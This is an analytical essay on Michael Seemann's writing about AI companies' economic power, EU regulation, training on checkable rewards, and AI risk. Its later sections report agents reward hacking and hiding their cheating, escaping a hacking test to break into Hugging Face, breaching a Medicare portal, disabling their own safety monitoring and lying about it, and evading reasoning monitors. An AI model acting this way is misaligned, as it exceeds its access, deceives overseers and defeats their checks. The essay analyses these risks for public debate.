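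Before his return, the *Financial Times* had suggested judging Huang by "wins over replacement", a baseball statistic for how many more games a team wins with a player than with a readily available substitute. Nvidia's substitute was Colette Kress, its finance chief, and the newspaper thought it absurd that Huang could be worth anything like $1.1 trillion more than she was. Seemann recognises the statistic as a version of his fallback gap, but he thinks investors were pricing what other people *allow* Huang to do. Nobody would let Kress, a salaried manager, take the same risks, even if she had the same temperament. Seemann takes this distinction between an entrepreneurial and a managerial class from the writer Max Read. He treats Huang's position as a permission structure, an arrangement that lets someone do what they would otherwise have to answer for.

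The figures support this only in part. Nvidia's value fell both because it lost Huang and because of what investors learned about the company from the scandal. The recovery is a better measure of Huang's value, because his return reversed the dismissal but not the revelations. But investors also saw from his return that the US government would intervene on Nvidia's behalf, which is valuable whoever runs the company. The gap between Huang and Kress was therefore probably smaller than $1 trillion. Seemann adds that surviving the scandal made Huang even more creditworthy. If so, it's a little odd that Nvidia ended up worth $100 billion less than it was at the start.

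The measure itself is also a problem, because Seemann uses it for risk, value, dependence, power and a company's protection from competitors. Some of these belong together, since the amount shareholders would lose without Huang also measures his power over them. Risk doesn't belong with them because it also depends on how likely the loss is.

### Circular financing

Seemann thinks Huang's financial role decided the matter. Following the AI critic Gary Marcus, he describes Nvidia as the bank, or "cash pump", of the AI industry. Nvidia helps its customers borrow money, they use it to buy Nvidia's chips, and the chips serve as security for the loans. The sales support Nvidia's share price, which makes it easier to finance the next customer. Nvidia has also invested directly in its customers. In September 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed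 Nvidia's systems.

Lending to buyers isn't unsound in itself, and carmakers do it too. It works for Nvidia as long as the borrowers eventually earn enough from customers outside the circle. If they don't, Nvidia's loans go bad just when a glut of used chips makes the collateral worth less.

AI companies also borrow heavily. In *Krasse Links No 92*, Seemann quotes a Reuters report that the companies with the largest data centres are expected to borrow a record $420 billion on the bond market in 2027, 60 per cent more than in 2026. AI-related companies pay about 1.15 percentage points more interest than the US government, compared with an average of 0.78 for solid corporate borrowers. On $420 billion, the extra 0.37 points would come to roughly $1.6 billion a year, a small enough sum to help explain why, as Seemann says, these companies now borrow almost regardless of the interest rate. He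 worries less about them going bankrupt than about the volume of their borrowing, which drives up interest rates for governments and therefore for everybody else.

That makes his talk of a bubble harder to assess. In *Krasse Links No 51*, Seemann was already calling it a "weird" bubble in spring 2025, when Microsoft had frozen plans for 1.5 gigawatts of its own data centres, but the boom continued. In *Krasse Links No 91*, he quotes an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX could together be worth well over $5 trillion. The 3,365 technology companies that went public in the United States between 1980 and 2025 were worth a total of $4.1 trillion when they began trading, before adjusting for inflation. Shareholders may well be overpaying. But bondholders don't seem to expect a collapse, since they ask for only about a third of a percentage point extra. Seemann attributes this spread to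 volume rather than fear of default, which also suggests that they don't.

### Selling the remedy

Seemann makes a more serious accusation, which he takes from Zeb Larson's writing in *Fast Company*, that AI companies break the internet and then sell the fix. Their models have become very good at finding flaws in software. Larson notes that the companies themselves give the loudest warnings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, doubts that all the bugs can be patched, and Jason Clinton of Anthropic speaks of a "vulnerability tsunami". The companies are also moving into the security business, and OpenAI's Patch the Planet project looks for flaws in open-source software. Seemann compares OpenAI and Anthropic to Mafia bosses because they created a fallback gap and now offer themselves as the solution to it.

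But earlier in the same issue he quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who says of the time before AI, "We were never secure. It was all a fantasy." According to Stamos, the flaws were always there, but attackers were held back because only a few hundred people had the skill to exploit the hardest ones, and a large operation needed a whole team. Now he can take a Microsoft security update, work out on his own desktop computer which flaw it repairs, and write code to attack machines that haven't installed it. This still takes some skill, but he expects that to change soon.

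So OpenAI and Anthropic made the internet's existing flaws far cheaper to exploit, but they didn't create them. This largely matches Seemann's own model, in which the cost of starting an attack is falling towards zero while the cost of maintaining systems soars. The Mafia comparison also fails because a racketeer can call off the threat, whereas neither company can stop an attacker who uses somebody else's model. And security researchers have spent decades looking for flaws to report, often for a reward.

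A weaker version of the charge holds up even without bad intentions. Once attackers have strong models, a hospital without one is in more danger, so its fallback gap grows and it will pay more for protection. How much power that gives OpenAI or Anthropic depends on how many other companies can sell the hospital the same protection.

### Lock-in without a network

Seemann points out in *Krasse Links No 92* that people who leave X can't take their followers with them, so X only has to be better than the alternative within each niche. A chatbot's users mostly don't meet one another. When a messaging service grows from ten users to twenty, the possible connections between them rise from 45 to 190, while the same growth for a chatbot only raises the number of connections from ten to twenty, because each user connects only to the machine.

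Chatbots do have weaker, indirect network effects. More customers bring in money and feedback, which can help improve the model, and a popular model attracts programmers who build products on it. But these are advantages of size that a rich competitor can buy, unlike the presence of a user's friends on a social network.

The same issue contains a better guide to lock-in among AI companies. The programmer Brandon Thomas had Anthropic's Claude recreate Adobe's main programs, including Photoshop and Premiere, and released the results as open source. Seemann doubts that this will bring Adobe down. He says Adobe's protection has always come from its file formats, the muscle memory of millions of employees, and each team's need to work with the same tools as everybody else, rather than from its code.

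AI companies have some protection of this kind. A chatbot may store years of conversations, and a firm may have spent months connecting a model to its files and testing it on its own work. An agent that handles somebody's email and purchases will be even harder to replace. But people give a chatbot instructions in ordinary language, so they have little to relearn when they switch. Developers can also connect different companies' models to other software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024 and its rivals adopted. And if a model can rewrite Photoshop, it can presumably also rewrite a firm's connections to its current supplier.

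The AI market looks more fluid than social media did. Revenue shifted between the leading companies in 2026, and the best open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, were only months behind. Many customers therefore have a tolerable alternative and a small fallback gap, at least for work that doesn't need the latest model. The sociologist Philipp Staab, whom Heinritz and Sexl quote in their introduction, says that a few private companies have conquered the market itself. That description fits Amazon and Apple, since other firms sell through their stores. A company that sells access to its own model is still mainly a seller, although a large and heavily indebted industry now depends on its success. The continuity with platforms is strongest where an established platform company, such as Google or Microsoft, offers a model to its existing users.

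### Platform law and the AI Act

Seemann's 2021 book has a long chapter on politics. It covers interdependence, then the domestic, foreign and security policy of networks, according to the table of contents published by bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. Seemann applies these policy terms, normally used for states, to companies that govern their users and negotiate with governments. A reviewer for the trade union ver.di read the book as an account of how platforms act as new mechanisms of regulation and what their relationship with states means for democracy.

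The 2024 essay suggests why states find this power hard to limit. Nike's brand depends on trademark law, which a legislature can change, but a graph depends on no such law, so governments have to regulate the company's control of it directly. The European Union tries to do this in its Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from favouring their own services, requires them to let users take their data elsewhere, and requires WhatsApp to connect with rival messaging services that ask for it. In Seemann's terms, rules like these improve people's alternatives. The Digital Services Act deals with what happens on the platforms, and requires those with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society.

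Lawmakers wrote both acts before ChatGPT came out. The Digital Markets Act, as adopted in 2022, lists search engines, social networks and virtual assistants among the services it covers, but has no separate entry for generative AI. The EU's AI Act does cover generative AI, but for a different purpose. Its rules for companies that offer general-purpose models may make the models safer, but don't make them easier to replace. Since August 2025, these companies have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training material. For the most powerful models, they also have to test for serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them under the Act since August 2026.

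Seemann makes two proposals in *Krasse Links No 91*, though he doesn't discuss the AI Act there. He wants companies to be liable for what their bots do, and he wants a ban on unsupervised training with automatically checked answers, in which software alone decides which of a model's attempts to reward. He wants at least one person to look at every solution before it goes into the training data. He estimates that such training may involve many millions of attempts. At five minutes each, a million solutions would keep about fifty people busy for a year, and solutions to hard problems take far longer to read. The ban would therefore mainly slow training down, and Seemann says the leading companies would dislike this. He is more suspicious of limits that the companies propose themselves. He agrees with the writer Cory Doctorow that "Pacing the Frontier", a plan for them to slow down together,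 would help them hide their doubtful finances for longer.

His demand for liability is closer to becoming law, at least in Europe. He quotes the author Ted Chiang, who says that American software makers face virtually no product liability. An EU directive from 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. People can then claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the maker was careless. But only individuals can claim, so a company would have to rely on other laws if an AI agent broke into its servers. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

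Copyright is another way to limit AI companies, but Seemann's theory gives a reason for caution. In *Krasse Links No 92* he endorses Doctorow's argument that over the past fifty years governments have extended copyright while artists have become poorer and media companies richer. As labels and publishers merged, artists had fewer buyers to choose from and had to sign away whatever rights they were given. They could easily have to sign away a new right to payment for AI training too.

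The rule Seemann criticises most directly is a secrecy clause in a 2024 EU regulation on the energy efficiency of data centres. *Krasse Links No 83* discusses an April 2026 investigation by Investigate Europe and Tech Policy Press, in which reporters found that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had drafted the clause and the Commission had put it into the regulation. Operators have to report each data centre's energy and water use, but the public sees only national totals. Ten legal scholars said the clause might violate the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that guarantees access to environmental information. One of them, Jerzy Jendrośka, had spent 19 years on the body that monitors compliance with the treaty and couldn't recall a comparable case.

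Seemann argues that the secrecy hides what happens if the bet on AI fails, which makes it easier to overestimate the chance of success. His claim is slightly overstated when applied to the Commission, which receives the figures, but it fairly describes the position of people who live near a planned data centre and want to know how it will affect their water supply. More people will be in that position, since the EU intends to triple its data-centre capacity within five years.

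Seemann doesn't expect European governments to resist American technology companies for long. In the same issue he comments on a manifesto by Palantir, the US data-analysis company, which he calls tech-fascist. He predicts that politicians such as J. D. Vance and Marco Rubio will take up its programme after Trump, and that Europeans, relieved that "the adults are back", will sign every contract put in front of them. He offers no evidence for this. He thinks sovereignty is at stake, which he defines again in *Krasse Links No 93* as not having to take a path. By that standard Europe needs a model good enough that it could turn a contract down, even if it isn't the best in the world. Open-weight models make that possible as far as software is concerned, but running them for a whole continent would still take an enormous number of chips, most of them from Nvidia.

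## What Seemann thinks AI can do and where he sees the danger

Seemann expects AI to keep improving at tasks whose results a computer can check, but he thinks the training behind this improvement also makes AI harder to control. He rejects the idea that a machine mind is awakening and doesn't expect AI to wipe out humanity. He fears that AI agents will attack systems everybody relies on, and that people will let software make decisions they should take responsibility for themselves.

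### Training on answers that software can check

The training method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers give a model problems whose answers software can check, for example by running tests on a program the model has written. The model makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind of text that led to right answers. Nobody has to show it a solution. Companies also still use an older method in which people rate a model's answers, which keeps that training close to what people can judge. In *Krasse Links No 91*, Seemann compares the newer method to AlphaGo, a program that first learned the board game Go from human games and then found unknown moves by playing against itself.

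He concludes in *Krasse Links No 94* that this is why AI is succeeding first in programming, hacking and parts of mathematics. Following Eryk Salvaggio, he expects the same models to fail where no such check exists. But that boundary can move. Mathematics became well suited to training AI partly because people had spent years building Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

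Even in programming, a test covers only part of the job. *Krasse Links No 87*, from July 2026, quotes an estimate by the data company Entelligence that, of each dollar firms spend on AI coding tools, 44 cents go to fixing the tools' bugs, 27 to rewriting code, and 11 to other inefficiencies in reviewing it. Only 18 cents' worth reaches users. This is one company's estimate, and newer models may do better, but it illustrates Seemann's point that AI makes software cheap to start and expensive to maintain.

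He worries more about what the checks reward. If a model passes a test by tampering with it, software that looks only at the result will count this as a success, and training will make the model more likely to cheat again. Researchers call this reward hacking. Seemann sees it as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He adds that a model can learn to hide its cheating in the same way. So the training that takes models beyond what people know how to do also makes them more likely to deceive their testers.

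His main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. By his account, OpenAI had given two models practically unsolvable tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Their agents soon found a way to fake the results, but then looked for a way past a nonexistent checker they called "the scorer". They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how to fool it. OpenAI had blocked several earlier escapes from the test environment, but each time the agents had found another way out.

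In July, Seemann suspected OpenAI of provoking the incident for publicity. He called the coverage *Kritihype*, a term from the technology scholar Lee Vinsel for criticism that advertises the thing it criticises. By September, after reading much more about the case, he still thought the publicity suited the companies, but now saw an "enormous risk" for the future.

Seemann explains the agents' behaviour without giving them a will. OpenAI had trained them to persist so that they wouldn't keep bothering users with questions. They worked as a swarm because splitting up a job keeps each model's instructions short. Most of the agents got nowhere, and the break-in looks planned only to somebody who ignores those failures. This is a good argument against inferring intentions from the logs, but it is less reassuring about safety, since a break-in does the same damage whether or not the agent intended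 it.

### The halting problem and the Riemann hypothesis

Seemann bases his account of AI's limits on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program, *H*, existed, somebody could write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D* itself, then runs forever if *H* predicts that *D* stops, and stops if *H* predicts that *D* runs forever. *H* would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

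Turing used this kind of argument to show that no procedure can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof. A computer can still check a given proof mechanically, so it can go through all possible proofs in order of length and will find one if it exists. If none exists, the search never ends. Seemann thinks AI works in this gap, where a machine can confirm a yes but not a no. "The machine can find, but it cannot give up," he writes, and he offers this as a metaphor for AI agents that keep pursuing dead ends.

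It works as a metaphor but proves nothing about AI in particular, because Turing's result applies to any procedure, including one that a person follows with pencil and paper. For some two thousand years, people tried to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms, until nineteenth-century mathematicians showed that it couldn't be done. People give up on a proof because they are tired or have a better idea, without knowing whether one exists. A developer can also give an agent a time limit. Turing's theorem doesn't settle whether agents give up at sensible moments, which has to be tested by experiment.

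The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how far a machine can get in this space. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's model, Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. Seemann, relying on an early article by the German technology site Heise, called it only probably solved. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

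Part of his reservation still stands. Lean checks that each step follows from the ones before, but people have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If somebody had defined one of its terms wrongly, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of something else. But Seemann is wrong that people can make this judgement only once somebody understands the proof well enough. They need to understand only the statement and the definitions it depends on, which are tiny compared with the 17 million lines they can leave to the computer. Understanding the proof still matters because it can show why the hypothesis is true and what else might follow.

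In *Krasse Links No 93*, Seemann describes what mathematicians lose when AI gives them only the result. He quotes the physicist Florian Aigner, who compares AI to somebody who cancels your trip around the world and hands you a photo album of it. Seemann sees translators and programmers shifting from finding a path to checking one. He thinks this shift is happening in every field, though he expects it to make human judgement more valuable.

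His evidence comes from an experiment that the economist Filipe Campante and colleagues ran with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Readers who had tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones trusted all news less, including the *Süddeutsche*, but they visited the newspaper more and were more likely to remain subscribers. That suggests people value a trustworthy source more when fakes are common. The experiment doesn't show how much work will be left for human checkers, and in the Riemann case software did nearly all the checking.

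### Whether agents can do research

Salvaggio's article gives Seemann more direct evidence of a limit. In a study from the summer of 2026, researchers took questions from other people's still unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They had AI agents design and run experiments to answer these questions and interpret the results. The papers' authors then graded the work. The agents could build the technical set-up but did badly at almost everything else. They ignored feedback and carried on with approaches that had plainly failed.

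An assessment from November suggests otherwise. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Readers can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

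Both findings can be true, because the agents in the study had to do the research alone, whereas at Anthropic people can choose the questions and drop the failures while AI does much of the work in between. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, which Seemann expects AI to get better at. Still, he has less reason for any comfort he might take from the study, because AI can speed up research without good judgement if people supply it, and models are improving so quickly that a test from the summer may soon be out of date.

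### Rounding up the odds

Seemann's idea of danger starts with a formula. In *Krasse Links No 83*, Seemann describes the value of a course of action as

value = *p* × U(success) + (1 − *p*) × U(failure)

where *p* is the probability that it succeeds and U is how good or bad each outcome would be. He thinks people get through everyday life by rounding *p* up to 1, which removes failure from the calculation.

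Suppose a firm lets an AI agent pay its bills. The agent gets 99 out of 100 right, each correct payment is worth 1, and a mistake costs 200. The value of each payment is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−200) = −1.01

so the firm loses on average. If it rounds 0.99 up to 1, the same payment seems to be worth +1. Experience may not correct the error for some time, because the chance of seeing no mistake at all in the first 50 payments is about 60 per cent.

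Seemann uses a car accident as an example. Raffi Krikorian, a former Uber manager who now works at Mozilla, was driving his children on a familiar route in his Tesla, using "Full Self-Driving" mode, when it crashed. Krikorian blames what psychologists call the vigilance decrement, the way attention fades when people watch a system that almost never fails. He cites a study in which drivers who had used adaptive cruise control for a month were more than six times as likely to look at their phones. When such a system hands back control, drivers need five to eight seconds to grasp what is happening, which can be too long.

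A chatbot's mistakes are harder to notice. In 2023 a court punished a New York lawyer for citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. Seemann says unnoticed mistakes like these add up to an "attention debt" until something goes badly wrong. In *Krasse Links No 91* he reports a more dangerous case, based on a CNN investigation, which one of CNN's sources said "almost started a war". In spring 2026 a US military analyst used a chatbot for a report that said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were already in the air when officials looked into the report and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

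The formula breaks down when Seemann gives death a value of minus infinity. Any chance of death would then make an action infinitely bad, so nobody could sensibly cross a road. He concludes that people can only take part in traffic by deceiving themselves. It's more plausible that they treat death as a very large but finite loss and accept a tiny risk of it for something they want. Infinite losses also make it impossible to compare a risk of one in a hundred with one in a billion.

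Arguments about extreme risks from AI often multiply a small or unknown probability by an enormous loss, such as everyone dying and no future generations being born. Seemann doesn't connect his account of how people learn about risk to these arguments, but it gives them some force. He says failure becomes real to people only through pain. He takes up the philosopher Paul Virilio's idea that every technology produces its own kind of accident, and adds that the accident can take decades to happen. By his count, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island came 24 years after civil nuclear power was introduced. He is convinced that the real accident of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is still to come.

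He doesn't say what that accident would be, so the prediction is almost impossible to test. He also doesn't discuss accidents that would kill everyone. People can learn from a car crash or a reactor accident because most of them survive it, but nobody would be left to learn from an accident like that. They would have to act before it happened, which Seemann thinks people are bad at.

### Algorithms as permission

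Seemann thinks the worst harm AI already does is in war. *Krasse Links No 94* discusses Eyal Weizman's review, in the *London Review of Books*, of *NAZA*, a film in which Israeli soldiers talk about the software they used to choose targets in Gaza. Seemann, who has called the war there a genocide since 2024, sees the software as a permission structure that spares the soldiers from answering for the killing.

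Weizman begins in late 2000, long before modern AI, when the Israeli army's chief legal adviser, Daniel Reisner, wrote rules for when an assassination was lawful. The laws of war forbid attacks that would harm civilians excessively in relation to the military gain, but they don't specify how many deaths are too many, and Reisner wanted an "exchange rate". The United States used one in Iraq in 2003. An analyst told Weizman that he had to keep civilian deaths per strike below 30. If the software predicted more, the air force changed the bomb or the angle until the number fell to about 25. If that didn't work, the strike needed the defence secretary's approval.

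According to the review, an Israeli system called Lavender used phone data to estimate whether somebody belonged to Hamas, and a certainty of 85 per cent was enough to approve killing him along with his family. Approval took twenty seconds on average. The army had marked 70,000 people as targets and by default accepted twenty civilian deaths for each low-ranking one. Applied to all 70,000, that ratio would allow 1.4 million civilian deaths in a territory of just over two million people. The Israeli army has disputed such accounts. It told the *Guardian* in April 2024 that it didn't use AI to identify militants and that its systems were only tools for analysts.

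Weizman asks why an army that wanted to bomb indiscriminately would bother with AI. Part of the film's answer, he writes, is that the technology makes killing look scientific and lets the army claim that it tries to spare civilians. The work is also divided among programmers, lawyers, officers and pilots, so each can feel like a small part of a system. Seemann generalizes this with Derrida's claim that only the undecidable can be decided, because everything else is calculation. Reisner's exchange rate made a moral decision look like a calculation and hid the person who should have answered for it. Seemann thinks only a being with a body that can be hurt can take responsibility. He had already argued in *Krasse Links No 87* that a language model has nothing to lose when it speaks, whereas people always risk being misunderstood or disgraced.

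The argument about permission is convincing and doesn't depend on how clever the software is. The American program of 2003 was crude by today's standards, but its limit of thirty also gave permission. Vulnerability explains less. It may show why a machine can't take responsibility, but the soldiers in the film could be hurt and still passed their responsibility on. One of them preferred to leave the decision to AI rather than to somebody whose friend had just been killed, so vulnerability can also lead to revenge. The soldiers lacked a superior or a court that would hold them to account.

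### Superintelligence, extinction and the far future

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, was warning in the media that AI companies were close to building a superintelligence that could end in catastrophe. Seemann responded in *Krasse Links No 91*, calling such talk the "feverish delusion" of the "AI bros". He says he currently sees no plausible path by which uncontrollable hacking agents could exterminate humanity. But he thinks the internet could become unusable because nobody would want to risk running systems that swarms of agents constantly attack. He also thinks it possible that a person could trigger an "extinction event" by using AI stupidly, as in his example of the Chinese ship.

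Seemann takes one part of the warnings seriously. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that he could no longer guarantee control over AI once it started to improve itself. Seemann thinks Amodei is already seeing a growing loss of control, or *Kontrollverlust*, the term Seemann named his blog after, and that training on checkable answers is causing it. He expects the agents to get better at hiding what they do, leaving investigators with fewer of the written reasoning steps that helped them reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in.

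Seemann says very little about longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. *Krasse Links No 90* calls it a "eugenic Silicon Valley ideology" in passing, in a polemic about race science at universities. He gives no argument for the label, and it doesn't follow from the view itself, since somebody can care about people who will live in a thousand years without wanting to control who has children.

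A more careful critique is AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). The organisation, which studies the social effects of automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to focusing only on artificial general intelligence. It thinks superintelligence gets too much attention when existing models urgently need regulation. It also finds gaps in longtermism and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, when people apply them to the social and political effects of AI. Seemann shares AlgorithmWatch's concern with the present but is much more dismissive of his opponents. He also treats loss of control as already happening rather than a distant risk.

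People who worry about losing control of AI can accept almost everything Seemann says about how it happens. Their argument doesn't require a conscious machine either, because an agent that persistently pursues a goal has a practical reason to get more access, avoid interruption and hide anything that might get it stopped. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June, one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government didn't learn of the breach until September, *Information Age* reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

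Two other cases are closer to the central fear. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Seemann's prediction about hidden reasoning was starting to come true. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), says that in some tests the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

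None of these cases shows that AI could kill everyone. People found out about each of them, and the Australian prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. But Seemann's failure to see a plausible path to extinction is weak evidence that there isn't one. A chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to say how. If agents keep getting better at both hacking and concealment, as he expects, the cases people have caught so far will be weaker and weaker evidence that they will catch the next one. His own formula also gives him reason not to treat a small chance of disaster as zero.

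In practice Seemann doesn't quite do that. He demands that a person check every solution before it enters the training data, which might catch some of the cheating that safety researchers fear. He also demands that companies be liable for what their agents do, but this would work better for a breached data portal than for a catastrophe. A company can't pay more in damages than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to avoid the very largest losses.
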